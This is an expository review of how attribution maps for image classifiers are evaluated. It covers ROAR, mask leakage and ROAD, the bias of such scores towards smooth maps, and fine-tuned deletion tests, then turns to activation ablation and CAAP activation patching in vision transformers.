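Their benchmark is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It scores attribution maps, which give every pixel a number for its importance to the output:

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by importance.
3. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, in both sets.
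4. Train a new classifier of the same design from random starting weights on the masked training set, and measure its accuracy on the masked test set. Do this five times and average.
5. Repeat the procedure with rankings that ignore the classifier. Hooker and colleagues used random pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

Lower accuracy after retraining means a better map, because masking the pixels it ranked highest removed more of the information a classifier could learn from. A map fails the test if it does no better than a random choice of pixels. The test takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 kinds of map on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and masks the rest. In total, they made 540 modified datasets and trained five ResNet-50s on each, or 2,700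 models.

Three of the maps came from single calculations. The gradient map records how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backprop computes a similar map but blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, and the third was Integrated Gradients. The other maps mostly combined 15 maps of the same image, each with different random noise added. SmoothGrad averages the 15 maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. These are some of the ImageNet results:

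| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% masked (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Sobel edges | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% | 53.4% |

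The three basic maps all seemed to work without retraining, since masking their top pixels lowered accuracy quickly. After retraining, masking those pixels lowered accuracy less than masking random ones. Hooker and colleagues report this for every dataset and removal level, but in their figures Guided Backprop is slightly ahead of random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels are removed. Plain SmoothGrad was no better than a single map, though it needed 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random by a wide margin on all three datasets. Squaring a single map, which ranks pixels by the size of their score and ignores its sign, helped only a little.

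The results of the reverse test, in the right-hand column of the table, are harder to explain. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because it separates the methods less well, but on ImageNet it nearly inverts the ranking. When a new classifier is trained on only the pixels a method ranks highest, VarGrad's pixels do worse than random ones and Guided Backprop's do best. A map might be good at finding necessary pixels but bad at finding sufficient ones, or the test might be affected by something besides the quality of the map.

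### The retrained model is a different model

An attribution map describes one trained classifier, but ROAR measures the accuracy of new classifiers trained on masked images. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR tests which variables matter to overall accuracy, and these need not be the ones behind any specific prediction.

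The difference matters most when an image contains the same cue twice. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of two bird species. One has a yellow beak and yellow feet, and the other has a black beak and black feet. The original classifier uses only the beak. If we mask the beak in the same way in every photograph, the classifier has nothing left to tell the birds apart, gives them all the same label and is right half of the time. A retrained classifier learns to use the feet and is right every time. Here are the results for three attribution maps that rank the beak, the feet and the sky:

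| Ranking by the map | Original classifier, top 1 masked | Retrained classifier, top 1 masked | Original classifier, top 2 masked | Retrained classifier, top 2 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, sky, feet (correct) | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Feet, beak, sky (wrong) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sky, feet, beak (wrong) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first map is correct, because the original classifier uses the beak and ignores the sky and the feet. But ROAR scores it the same as the map that ranks the sky first, and worse than the map that ranks the feet first. Retraining has hidden the original classifier's reliance on the beak, which the map was meant to show.

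The same thing would happen with a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. If someone masks the snow and retrains, the new classifier can learn to recognize the animals instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, so the map that correctly highlighted the snow would get a poor score. This should worry anyone auditing a classifier for bad habits, because the habits worth catching are often shortcuts that the classifier uses even though another cue would have worked as well.

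Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't drop, either the inputs were uninformative or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. To detect such redundancy, they test several removal levels and look for a sudden fall once the last copy disappears. In the bird example, accuracy does fall suddenly at the second level for one of the wrong maps, but this can't show which copy the original classifier used. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* makes a related point with a dataset of two images from two classes. ROAR's accuracy falls only when the mask has erased all the pixels that distinguish the two images, so maps that highlight different features can get the same result.

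Hooker and colleagues' own validation experiment shows the difference between the two questions. They generated examples with 16 features that all shared strong noise, but only four features carried any signal about the label. They fitted a linear model and then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carried no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the four useful ones. They instead count this as a success for ROAR, because its results correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

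But a linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 features. They contain the shared noise, which the model subtracts from the four features that contain the signal. Removing the 12 makes the original model worse because it depended on them for this subtraction, but a new model can manage with the four alone. Both curves are therefore correct. ROAR's curve shows which features are needed to make predictions from the data, while the original model's curve shows which features that model uses.

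### What the outline of a mask gives away

A second side effect of retraining is that the new classifier can learn from the masks. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the classifier must report whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The retrained classifier then answers perfectly from the position of the flat patch. Because its accuracy hasn't dropped, the good map gets the worst possible score.

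They separate the two sources of information with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image after filling. I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the filled image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the benchmark should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add to the filled image, and it offsets the second. With a flat fill, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. In the left-or-right task the sum is 0 + 1 − 0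 = 1 bit, all of it from the mask.

The leak is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone, with no pixel values, for images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full photographs.

Leakage also explains why removal tests contradict each other. A test can remove the most important pixels first, where low accuracy is good, or the least important first, where high accuracy is good. A leaky mask keeps accuracy high in both cases, so the same map looks bad in one test and good in the other. Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad came last of four methods in the first test and top in the second. Over eight methods, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated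 ones and −1 reversed ones. The basic maps in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results fit the pattern, since their accuracy in both columns is above that of random pixels, whose masks leak nothing.

Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that hides the mask. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four beside it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the averages depend on each other, so they solve all the equations together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot exact averages. A second network that they trained to find the filled pixels was almost never wrong with a flat fill and did much worse with this one.

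With the new fill, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. The correlation between the rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels went first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important went first. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary and named the version without it ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR.

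Skipping the retraining also means that ROAD scores the original classifier again, which is an advantage. In the bird example, masking the beak would lower its accuracy, and the correct map would get credit. But the old drawback returns, because the score is meaningful only if the original classifier treats the interpolated pixels as ordinary. Agreement between rankings is indirect evidence for that. When a mask covers a whole object, the average of its surroundings is a smooth blur that few photographs contain. Researchers still use ROAD, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on ImageNet as its check against leakage.

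*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids an artificial fill in another way. It starts with poisoned images, which contain a planted feature that makes the model predict a chosen class, and replaces the pixels that the attribution map highlights with those from a clean version of the same image. This should leave little trace of the mask, but the method works only for features that the researchers planted.

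### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, attack the benchmark from a different side. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing data without access to its source can't add information about the source. If we blur an attribution map and use nothing except the map itself, then for any given image the blurred map can't contain more information about the classifier than the original did. In symbols, with Z for the classifier and the attribution method, A for the map, Ã for the blurred map and X for the image:

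I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

So if blurring improves a map's ROAR score, the improvement can't come from added information about the classifier. Song and colleagues first prove, with a two-pixel example, that a score can improve without added information. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. The map ranks the first pixel higher half of the time and the second pixel higher the other half, and this ranking reveals which pixel the model relies on. ROAR masks the top-ranked pixel. When that is the second pixel, the first still shows the label, so a retrained classifier is always right. Processing the map so that it always ranks the first pixel higher removes everything it revealed about the model. But ROAR then always masks the first pixel, which removes the only information about the label, so the score improves.

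This example proves only that the problem can occur, and it depends on the processed map happening to favour the right pixel. To test whether the problem occurs in practice, they applied two simple filters to a range of attribution maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds), with three removal levels. A Gaussian filter, which blurs the map, improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74. The filters also improved ROAD scores, in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons respectively.

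Neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between them in CIFAR-10. If a map's high values are scattered, masking removes a pixel but leaves its neighbour, and a new classifier can recover most of what was lost, much as it recovered the beak's information from the feet. Masking with a smooth map removes both pixels. Song and colleagues measured this effect on CUB-200 using two masks chosen without reference to any classifier. A retrained classifier was right 71% of the time when half of the image was removed as scattered random pixels, and 28% of the time when half was removed as one random rectangle.

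Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same effect five years earlier, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Their method, InputIBA, produces finely detailed maps, and in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 it scored slightly below two methods with smooth maps. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed their maps, the gap closed. They treated this as a small technical point in a test their method had passed anyway. Together with Song and colleagues' results, it suggests that small differences in ROAR scores mean little.

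Blurring a noisy map could bring its ranking closer to the truth, in which case the blurred map would deserve a better ROAR score. Similarly, the average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no information beyond the readings themselves, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any one of them. The theorem doesn't rule out such an improvement, because it limits how much information a map contains, while ROAR tests whether the ranking is right. The random rectangle is therefore stronger evidence against the benchmark, since it contains no information about the classifier and still easily beats scattered pixels.

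SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have beaten the random ranking partly because they remove solid areas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other maps, like the random ranking, removed pixels scattered over the image. Solid areas probably don't explain everything, because VarGrad lowered accuracy by more, relative to random pixels, than a random rectangle did. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 42% after masking the top 10% of pixels according to VarGrad applied to gradients, and 60% after masking random pixels. On CUB-200, accuracy was 66% after masking a random rectangle of that size, and 76% after masking random pixels. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ.

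Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting each map's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, along with its score. In a straight-line fit, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods.

### Training once on masks that ignore the map

The masks in the training set leak the class because they come from the attribution map. Random masks can't reveal the class, and one round of training is enough for every map. Jain and colleagues had also retrained classifiers on images with up to half of the patches removed at random. Two later benchmarks build on this idea.

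Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, proceed in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random parts removed, up to a fraction β of each image.
2. For each test image, take the s pixels that the map ranks highest and remove a random share α of them, but never more than a fraction β of the whole image.
3. Subtract the accuracy on these images from the accuracy on complete ones. A large fall means that the pixels were necessary. To test sufficiency, remove pixels from outside the top s, where a small fall is better.

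The cap in the second step keeps the damage to test images within the range used in training. For example, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so β = 0.1 sets a limit of 5,017. If the map selects 10,000 pixels and α is 0.8, the method would remove 8,000 pixels without the cap, but it removes only 5,017 with it.

F-Fidelity needs one fine-tuning run per classifier, however many maps are under test, whereas ROAR needs new models for every map and removal level. It tests whether removing part of what a map highlights hurts a version of the classifier that is used to missing pixels. To check the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues degraded an attribution method's maps with increasing amounts of random change, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier benchmarks did for images, text and time series. Ordinary removal without fine-tuning sometimes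 gave completely random maps better scores than maps that agreed with the known answer.

That check may not detect the bias towards blur. Random changes usually make a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a benchmark that favored smooth maps would also rank the versions correctly. The cap also limits only the number of missing pixels, not their arrangement. If the map selects one compact object, the missing pixels at test time form a dense cluster, while the classifier may have trained on images with missing pixels spread evenly.

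Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match training and test more exactly by allowing only one kind of damage. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the classifier with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. At test time they blank out each patch in turn and record how far the logit falls. They then sum the attribution map's values within each patch and compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops in the logit. The average correlation over all test images is the "in-domain single-deletion score". Half is the right proportion because each test comparison is between one damaged copy and the intact image. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, so the mask can't leak the class.

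The fine-tuning takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and produces a slightly different model. Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. The probabilities that the two versions assigned to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Channels in the last convolutional layer responded to roughly the same photographs before and after fine-tuning.

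The effect on damaged images was larger. With the single most harmful patch blanked out, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points and the fine-tuned one's by 23. Hesse and colleagues think the classifier improved because it got used to blank patches, which would mean about a third of the original fall was a reaction to the blank patch itself. But fine-tuning could also have taught the classifier to use a second cue when the first is missing, as the retrained bird classifier did when it switched to the feet. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, although the similarity tests make a wholesale change of cues unlikely.

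Fine-tuning changed the ranking of the methods only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the scores with and without it. It did change which method came first. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM beat a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from random pixel values, 0.342 to 0.261, but with fine-tuning it lost, 0.236 to 0.255. Filling the patches with noise or a blur instead of zeros left the ranking almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. The Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients scores are all low, given a maximum of 1. BagNet-33, a network designed to combine evidence from small local patches, scored 0.797, so a model whose structure suits the test can do well on it.

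Hesse and colleagues' score and ROAR disagree about SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two methods that did best in ROAR. Applying SmoothGrad-Squared to Integrated Gradients reduced retrained ImageNet accuracy to 29% in ROAR, against 68% for Integrated Gradients alone. In Hesse and colleagues' test, the combination did worse, scoring 0.075 against 0.196 for Integrated Gradients alone. Squaring discards the sign of each pixel's contribution. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters when only a little of the image is missing, and that the size matters more when most of it is gone. A map can do well on one test and poorly on the other because their score measures how far the logit would move if a single patch disappeared, whereas ROAR tests which pixels must be removed before a new classifier can no longer learn the class.

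Deleting one patch at a time also brings back the beak-or-wing problem. When the beak and wing are in different patches, a map that correctly highlights both doesn't score any higher for it. F-Fidelity can remove both at once if the cap is large enough to cover them.

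## The case for ablating activations inside the model

Ablating an activation changes one intermediate result while the network runs, leaving the photograph and the trained weights alone. Masking changes the photograph, and masking followed by retraining also replaces the classifier. Ablation can therefore test claims about how a model works inside that masking can't. For example, to test whether head 7 of layer 5 passes information about beaks to the class token, a researcher can replace that head's output while the beak stays in full view. Painting the beak grey can't test this, because it affects every head in the network.

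A vision transformer builds up evidence for a class as its patches exchange information through attention. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that changing the pixels tests this evidence only indirectly.

A hypothetical classifier adds 2 points to the bird logit for a beak, 2 for a feathered body, and 4 more when a middle layer detects that the beak and body belong together, for a total of 8. Masking either the beak or the body lowers the logit by 6, and masking both lowers it by 8. A researcher can calculate from these results that the combination contributes 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 points, but can't tell which part of the network computes it. With ten regions, there would also be 1,024 combinations of masks to run. Ablating the component that combines the beak and body lowers the logit by 4 while leaving both visible.

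### What replaces the activation

Every ablation needs a replacement value, just as every mask needs a fill. Let a(x) be a component's activation on image x, and split it into two parts:

a(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the component's average activation over a dataset, and d(x) is the deviation from that average on this particular image. Write f(x; a′) for the network's output on x when the component's activation is a′. The common choices for a′ are:

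- Zero ablation: a′ = 0
- Mean ablation: a′ = μ
- Resample ablation: a′ = a(x_r) = μ + d(x_r), where x_r is a reference image
- Noise ablation: a′ = a(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with an average of zero
- Optimal ablation: a′ = a\*, the constant that minimises E[L(f(X; a), f(X))]

In the last formula, L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's, and E averages over images X. The types differ in what they remove:

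| Ablation | Deletes | Leaves or puts in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ and d(x) | Nothing |
| Mean | d(x) | μ |
| Resample | d(x) | μ, plus the reference image's deviation d(x_r) |
| Noise | Nothing outright | μ and d(x), obscured by ε |
| Optimal | μ and d(x) | The constant that does the least harm |

Li and Janson call a method "total" if the replacement contains no information about x, and "partial" otherwise. Noise ablation is partial because it adds noise to a(x) without removing it. Resampling is also partial when the reference image matches x in everything except the feature under study. If the reference is the same photograph with the bird painted out, the replacement still contains information about the branch and the sky.

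Suppose a channel outputs 12 on photographs with a bird and 8 on the others, and half of the photographs have a bird, so its mean activation μ is 10. Later layers add half of the channel's activation to the bird logit. On a bird photograph, zero ablation lowers the logit by 6, mean ablation by 1, and resample ablation by 2 if the reference image has no bird and by 0 if it has one. Noise doesn't change the logit on average, because the later layers in this example only scale and add, so positive and negative noise cancel out. Five of the 6 points lost under zero ablation come from μ, which adds the same amount to the logit on every photograph and so doesn't help the network tell photographs apart.

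The dataset used to compute μ also matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant. This is useful in the language models the paper studies. If every sentence in the dataset has the same grammar, the ablation leaves grammar processing alone and isolates the task. But preserving what is constant can also hide an effect. If we average our channel over bird photographs only, μ is 12, and mean ablation makes the channel appear to contribute nothing to recognizing birds.

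Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead measures the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. They replace the component with a constant, which they start at the mean and adjust by gradient descent until the ablated network's output is as close as possible to the original. No other total method can have a lower average loss. A random replacement, as in resampling, has a loss equal to the average of the losses of the constants it might draw, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

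In the example above, the optimal constant is the mean if L is the squared error, but not once the next layer has a threshold. Suppose this layer outputs the amount by which the channel exceeds 11, and zero otherwise, which is 1 for birds and 0 for everything else. Mean ablation sets the channel to 10, so the output is 0 for every photograph. This is wrong by 1 half of the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. The optimal constant is 11.5, which gives an output of 0.5 for every photograph and an error of 0.25. Li and Janson would attribute the extra 0.25 under mean ablation to spoofing, since the mean makes the next layer respond as if no photograph had a bird. But the channel never produces 11.5 either, so optimal ablation avoids spoofing without necessarily staying inside the training distribution.

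### One ablated run, step by step

In practice, researchers ablate with a hook, a small function that the software calls when a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. The hook can read the result, or overwrite it before the next part uses it. To mean-ablate head 7 of layer 5 in ViT-Base on a bird photograph:

1. Run the network on a few hundred reference images. The hook stores the head's output each time, which is 64 numbers for each of the 197 tokens, or 12,608 in all. Average each of these numbers over the images.
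2. Run the network on the bird photograph with no hook and record the bird logit.
3. Run it on the photograph again. Layers 1 to 4 compute exactly what they did before. In layer 5, the hook overwrites the 12,608 numbers with their averages and leaves the other 11 heads alone.
4. The network combines the 12 heads' outputs, adds the result to the tokens, and computes layers 6 to 12 from the altered tokens.
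5. Subtract the new bird logit from the old one.

The researcher can also restrict the replacement to the head's output at the class token, which tests only what the head contributes there.

Ablating a patch's token works in the same way, except that the hook overwrites the token's 768 numbers after layer 5. This removes the original patch and everything that layers 1 to 5 added to it, whereas ablating a head removes only one contribution to the token. Overwriting the token doesn't remove information that has already passed from the patch to other tokens.

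Ablation replaces the activation of one component at a time, but the activations after it change as well. Miller and colleagues call this a node ablation, because every later component receives the new value, and they warn that it can have unintended side effects. They describe a more precise alternative, edge ablation, which feeds the replacement to one chosen later component while all the others still receive the original.

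### Switching off channels in convolutional networks

Several papers between 2018 and 2020 applied zero ablation to image models by switching off whole channels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, wanted to know whether a channel that responds to a single class is especially important. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

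where μ_max is the channel's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A value of 1 means that the channel responds to one class only, and 0 means that it responds to all classes equally. They then clamped each channel to zero, a value they preferred after finding that the mean did more damage, and recorded how much the network's error rose.

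Selective channels were no more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was −0.428, so selective channels mattered somewhat less, although almost all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its highly selective units may be misleading.

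Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar experiments a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured accuracy on each class separately. They trained AlexNet, an older network, to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Removing a channel that responds to beds from its last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely changed because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

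For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and for one channel the drop was 50 points. Random changes would also lower accuracy on at least one of the 365 classes, but they would produce equally large gains, and Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains. A channel's selectivity predicted its largest class drop well. They also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for overall accuracy, so the two groups disagree about which output to measure, not about the effect of the ablation.

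Neither result shows what a channel detects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied both what channels detect and how much classification depends on them, using a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 scene classes. They used a segmentation model to outline objects in images, then gave each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer the label that best overlapped the regions where it was most active. They then zeroed each channel and ranked the channels by how much this reduced accuracy on a given class. The four most important channels for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

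Zeroing these four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger groups gave these results:

| Channels set to zero | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 channels are close to necessary and close to sufficient for this class. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the result doesn't come from picking channels that happened to matter for the test photographs. The right-hand column is a control. If zeroing 20 channels disrupted the network in general, accuracy on the other scenes would have dropped too, and it hardly did. Results were similar across all 365 classes, where removing the top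 20 channels for each class left an average accuracy of 53.0%.

The control can't rule out a disruption specific to ski resorts. The channels in these networks pass through a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so a snow channel outputs zero wherever there is no snow. Setting it to zero everywhere therefore gives the later layers false evidence that the photograph contains no snow, rather than just removing the evidence of snow. Part of the fall from 81.4% to 64.0% may come from the conflict between this false evidence and the ski slope that the other channels still represent.

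Ablation is easiest to defend in image generators, where there is no input picture to mask. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into an image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, wanted to know whether channels whose activity coincides with trees actually produce them. They took a GAN that draws churches and forced sets of channels to zero, or to a fixed high value k, at chosen locations. They defined the average causal effect of a set of channels U on an object class c as

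δ(U → c) = E[s_c(image with U forced to k)] − E[s_c(image with U forced to 0)]

where s_c records whether a segmentation model finds the object at that location. Because many channels contribute to one object, they searched for the set with the largest effect instead of testing channels singly.

In the 2020 paper, removing 20 tree channels took out more than half of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed, and the GAN drew the parts the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door channels added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. These outcomes are hard to explain as damage from unnatural activations, which would more likely produce smears than a plausible church wall. *GAN Dissection* also improved pictures by zeroing channels that caused visible flaws.

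### Inserting a patch's activations into a blank image

The channel experiments locate components and leave open which part of the photograph the model relies on. Causal Attribution via Activation Patching, or CAAP, uses activations to answer that second question as well. For a photograph x and a class y, it works as follows:

1. Run the vision transformer on x and store every token at every layer. Do the same for a blank white image x₀.
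2. Choose a patch p. Let S be the 3 by 3 block of patches centred on it.
3. Set up a new run that starts from the blank image's activations. In the first two-thirds of the layers, overwrite the tokens in S with their activations from the photograph.
4. Recompute the class token layer by layer. It now reads nine tokens from the photograph and the rest from the blank image. After the last overwritten layer, the nine tokens also go through the remaining layers as usual.
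5. Record the probability of class y. This is the score of patch p.

In symbols, for each overwritten layer l, the patched run c\* has

h_l(c\*)_S = h_l(x)_S and h_l(c\*)_¬S = h_l(x₀)_¬S

where h_l is the set of tokens at layer l and ¬S means every patch outside the block. The tokens outside the block keep their blank values throughout, so the photograph's content can reach the class token only from the nine inserted tokens.

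Doing this separately for 196 patches would take 196 runs. Izadi and colleagues instead add 196 class tokens to one run and use an attention mask so that each token reads its own block. A map then takes one such run, compared with thousands for RISE, plus a run on the photograph itself and a run on a blank image that can be reused for every photograph.

CAAP is a denoising test, so it measures whether a patch's tokens are sufficient. Pasting a patch's pixels into a blank image also tests sufficiency, but the patch then has nothing to interact with. In the invented classifier from the start of this section, a beak pasted alone onto white scores 2 points, because the middle layer has no body to match it with. In CAAP, the beak's token comes from a run that included the body, so it may also contribute the 4 points for the combination. However, a bare branch's token may also contain information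 from the beak and body, and CAAP would then credit the branch patch for a bird it doesn't show.

Izadi and colleagues stop at two-thirds of the depth to limit this. They found that patches of the same object attend to each other most in the middle layers, while attention from the object to the background grows later. When they varied the stopping point, intermediate depths also scored best. This evidence doesn't settle whether a token at that depth still represents its own patch.

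#### The results against input masking

CAAP came first on three of four large vision transformers in a comparison with ten other attribution methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. Each method was scored by subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score, two measures introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, and a higher result is better. CAAP scored 30.8 against 22.8 for the runner-up on ViT-L/16, 41.5 against 31.0 on CLIP-L/14, and 37.0 against 28.5 on DINOv2-L/14. On DeiT3-L/16, a gradient-based method beat it, 35.8 to 33.3. RISE also beat it, 23.1 to 20.3, on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that are difficult to classify.

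The most informative comparison is with two simple methods that do to pixels roughly what CAAP does to activations. One pastes each 3 by 3 block of patches into a blank image, and the other blanks the block out of the photograph. All three use the same blocks, so they differ only in what they change. These are the insertion scores minus the deletion scores:

| Model | CAAP | Pasting pixels into a blank image | Blanking pixels in the photograph |
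|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 20.4 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 18.8 |

The paper reports lower differences for pasting (10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2), but these don't equal its insertion scores minus its deletion scores, so the figures above are recalculated from those scores. Unless one of the scores is wrong, CAAP's advantage over pasting pixels is smaller than the paper reports. The advantage is still large on ViT-L/16, but on DeiT3-L/16 it is about 2 points, with an uncertainty of nearly 1 point on CAAP's score. Izadi and colleagues conclude that manipulating pixels alone doesn't reconstruct the evidence inside the model, which the results support far better for ViT-L/16 than for DeiT3-L/16.

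The pixel methods also scored worse on most measures of whether the map highlights the labelled object. CAAP's highest-scoring point fell on the object in 73% of photographs for ViT-L/16 and 83% for DeiT3-L/16, compared with 62% and 63% for pasting. Pasting did better for DINOv2-L/14, at 52% against 41% for CAAP. Petsiuk and colleagues' objection applies to this measure, since a classifier may rely on the background.

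On four convolutional networks, the method beat simply blanking pixels by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers cope better with unusual inputs, which would make interventions more trustworthy there. They cite smaller differences between insertion and deletion scores on the convolutional networks, but in their tables CAAP's difference is 42 to 49 points on these and 31 to 42 on the four large transformers. Insertion scores are generally lower on the convolutional networks, but deletion scores are much lower too. A low deletion score can mean either that a map is accurate or that the network collapses as soon as anything is blanked out.

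#### Does the blank context bring the distribution problem back?

Patching activations also takes the model outside its usual distribution, though in a different place. Each inserted token is a real activation from a real photograph, unlike a grey square. But the white image is unlike anything in the training set, and a run that combines nine tokens from a photograph with 187 from a white image is even more unusual. Izadi and colleagues concede that the patched run doesn't follow the usual distribution of activations, but they answer that the method performs well anyway and that vision transformers seem robust to this.

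The insertion and deletion scores changed little when the white image was replaced with a black one, the dataset's mean colour, random noise or blurred noise. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one particular blank, which researchers usually can't claim for fill colours in LIME. The test would not detect a distortion that all five blanks share. The classifier's response to an empty picture is less of a worry, because it is the same for every patch in a photograph and so can't change the patches' ranking.

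The paper criticises pixel masking for producing unnatural inputs, but it judges its own maps by deletion and insertion, which have the same problem because they replace pixels with a constant colour or a blur. In one respect this makes CAAP's results more impressive, because CAAP beat RISE on all four large models even though the deletion test should favour RISE.

CAAP may still score well partly because its maps are smooth. Neighbouring patches share six of the nine tokens in their blocks, which makes the maps smooth, and Song and colleagues found that smoothing a map is enough to improve its score in ROAR and ROAD. CAAP without the neighbouring tokens was the worst of the four versions that Izadi and colleagues tried. They attribute this to a single token carrying too little evidence to register in a blank image, but some of the improvement from adding neighbours could come from smoothness.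 Smoothness can't explain CAAP's lead over the two pixel methods, because they used the same blocks. Hesse and colleagues' test, in which the classifier has trained with blanked patches, would show how much of the lead over the other ten methods remains when the classifier is familiar with the kind of images used for scoring.

### When other components take over

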